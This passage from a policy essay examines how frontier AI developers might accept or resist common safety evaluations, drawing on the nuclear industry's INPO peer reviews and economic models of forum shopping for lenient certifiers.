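American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor's fuel. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously, so none has stayed out and taken a free ride on the others' efforts.

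INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years and judge it against common criteria in 15 areas. The operator receives a written report and an overall numerical score. These reviews take far more people than governments have so far assigned to testing AI. INPO has about 375 permanent and loaned employees and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million, 11 times CAISI's.

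The industry's collective insurer receives the evaluation reports, and a poor review can raise an operator's insurance rates. If an operator won't deal with a serious safety problem, INPO can take the matter to the operator's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

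Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The book draws on well over 100 interviews and covers the change in safety practices since Three Mile Island. According to King and Lenox, Rees attributed part of INPO's success to the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish operators who shirked. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with outsiders, as they could in the chemical studies, and can't easily separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC or the accident.

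King later drew a similar lesson from other industries in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He wrote that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

INPO also shows that a shared protocol can affect conduct even when results aren't published. Its members keep their results confidential and agree not to use them for competitive advantage. They follow a common protocol and face consequences for poor results, but skip publication, the third of the four degrees of acceptance. This would suit an AI developer that fears a public ranking, but it wouldn't help the hospital group choose between Heron and a rival.

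The nuclear arrangement would be hard to copy in full. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Nuclear operators also need a licence from the NRC, while no American agency licenses frontier models. Insurers could provide a closer substitute by using the results of a confidential common evaluation to set premiums, but they would first have to cover the risks it measures.

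### How sellers choose a certifier

Even if every developer agrees to outside checks, the checks may be weak if each developer chooses who carries them out. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice for anyone who needs an endorsement, such as a company that wants others to adopt its technology as a standard. "Forum shopping" means seeking the decision-maker most likely to give the answer one wants.

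The model has three stages. The seller picks a certifier and may offer buyers a concession, such as a lower price. The certifier then learns the product's hidden quality and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, buyers decide whether to adopt it. In the version in Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, a product's value to buyers is

*known strength + hidden quality + concession.*

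The certifier adds some fraction of the seller's profit to this value, and endorses the product if the total is at least zero. A certifier that gives more weight to profit is friendlier to the seller and endorses more products. But buyers know how friendly it is, so its endorsement persuades them less. The seller therefore wants the friendliest certifier that buyers will still believe.

Suppose buyers want a model with an expected safety score of at least 70. They think Heron's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 90, and the score of the model from Cedar, the careless rival, anywhere from 30 to 80. Without a certificate, Heron's expected score is 65 and Cedar's is 55, so buyers choose neither.

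Alder can hire an auditor with a pass mark of 50. If Heron passes, its score lies between 50 and 90, so buyers accept it because its expected score is 70. Heron has an 80 per cent chance of passing. Cedar needs an auditor with a pass mark of 60 to reach the same expected score, and its model has only a 40 per cent chance of passing. Cedar could improve its chances with a concession, such as promising to compensate customers for data leaks. If customers valued this promise at five points, they would accept an expected score of 65. An auditor with a pass mark of 50 would then be enough, and the chance of passing would rise to 60 per cent.

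The company with the better reputation can therefore use the more lenient auditor. Buyers' estimates are right on average, but half the time that Heron passes, its true score is below the 70 they want. The problem is worse if buyers don't know how strict each auditor is, which seems likely in a field as new as frontier AI auditing. Alder could then hire a very lenient auditor without making its certificate less convincing.

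Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. Organisations friendlier to a technology's owners demanded fewer concessions, such as free patent licences. More mature technologies, which the researchers expected to be stronger candidates, tended to go to friendlier organisations. The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields where owners had many organisations to choose from. These are correlations from patent licensing, not safety testing, but they fit the model's main predictions.

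Sellers can also try one certifier after another. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes a seller who often starts with a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then moves to an easier one if the product fails. Researchers do the same when they submit a paper to a leading journal first. Buyers learn to be suspicious of the easier certifier's approval because the product might have failed elsewhere.

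Farhi and colleagues find that publishing every rejection benefits sellers and leaves buyers less well informed about quality. A seller that can't hide a failure has less reason to try the demanding certifier. Disclosure works better when companies can't choose an easier test, so a common evaluation that publishes every result should also specify which test counts.

Developers can look for favorable auditors and benchmarks. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies is to hire its own auditor. A company can also choose which benchmarks to show when it announces a model, and a well-known developer may need only an easy one to reassure its customers.

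### Taking the choice away

One reply is to let companies choose only among auditors that meet a minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The standard contract terms they propose would also stop Alder from attracting a friendlier auditor with a better offer.

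If accreditation in the example excludes every auditor with a pass mark below 60, Heron's chance of passing falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The share of passes in which its true score is below 70 falls from a half to a third. But if another accredited auditor uses a pass mark of 70, Alder will still avoid that auditor. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, because the largest developers would choose which licensed organisation to hire.

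Having a government or an independent body draw the auditor by lot would go further, because Alder would get the stricter one half the time and could not know in advance which to prepare for. The auditor would also have less reason to please Alder, since leniency would not win it the next contract. However, the government might assign an auditor with the wrong expertise or one that suits its politics. The political risk is serious given the doubts about CAISI's independence.

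Neither remedy works if the developer controls access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Alder could accept an assigned auditor and then give it only the public version of Heron. The rules therefore have to specify what access the auditor gets, as well as who the auditor is.

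There is also an economic argument against intervening. In the working-paper version of *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the product is attractive. This argument is less persuasive for dangerous capabilities, because the basic model covers the interests of sellers and users, whereas a cyberattack with Heron would mostly harm people who had never bought it.

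A common evaluation with one protocol prevents individual companies from shopping for an easy test, but the industry can still do so as a group. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up their planned standards body without government oversight, they could choose the easiest test that legislators would still believe. Legislators, like the buyers in the model, could then demand a harder test or concessions, such as full publication, before treating the results as a reason not to regulate.

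### Five kinds of developer

Companies with different businesses will want different terms. The incentives described so far suggest the following pattern:

| Kind of developer | Most likely to accept | Most likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise seller | A shared protocol and published results on reliability and privacy | A published ranking on dangerous capabilities |
| Consumer platform | Access, on terms it helps to write | Published comparisons of harm to users |
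| Open-weight developer | Testing and publication after release | A limit that could block a release |
| Laboratory with no product | Confidential access, if a government or investor insists | Publication |
| Chinese developer | Public comparisons after release | Early access for American agencies |

Anthropic, which sells heavily to businesses, mostly fits the first row. It has the certificates that business customers expect, and its exchange of tests with OpenAI led to published results but no ranking. But it did not write its own report for Stanford's 2025 transparency index, which counts against the prediction because business customers might have valued one.

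A consumer platform has less to gain from a technical score, since few of its users will read one, and more to lose from a comparison of how chatbots treat teenagers, which could become evidence in court. Meta appears to prefer commitments it can control, which fits this row. Its private testing on Chatbot Arena also suggests that it accepts public comparison when it can choose which model to enter. But none of this evidence concerns harm to users, which the prediction is most specific about.

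Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test it, remove its safeguards and publish the results. The developer has given up control over the first three degrees for that model and can't recall every copy if a test goes badly, so its consent matters mainly before release. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the whole European code. That is more than the prediction implies, though a French company has to obey the underlying law anyway. Mistral's F in the Safety Index suggests that a company can publish its weights while being much less open about its safety practices.

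A laboratory with no product has no sales to protect or increase. Almost everything testers could see would be secret, and the laboratory would benefit from a milder law whether or not it took part. It is therefore the kind of developer most likely to free-ride. Safe Superintelligence, the clearest example, is not among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements or the six that signed the accord. Its absence fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the company may have had nothing ready to test. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement also would not apply to a laboratory without revenue.

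A Chinese developer has little to gain from goodwill in Washington, and giving an unreleased model to an American security agency could cause trouble at home. A good public score could still help it win foreign customers, so it might avoid working with the agency but join a comparison run by a neutral body. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek without an announced agreement, which fits the first part of this prediction but does not show whether DeepSeek would join a neutral comparison.

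A minimum-participation rule that waited for all five kinds of developer would probably never take effect. Organisers can test open models, including Chinese ones, without their developers' agreement once they are released, and publish the scores beside those of the companies that joined. The rule should therefore count only developers whose models outsiders can't test properly without their help, mainly the large companies that keep their weights private. There are few enough of these that each would know its refusal could stop the evaluation.
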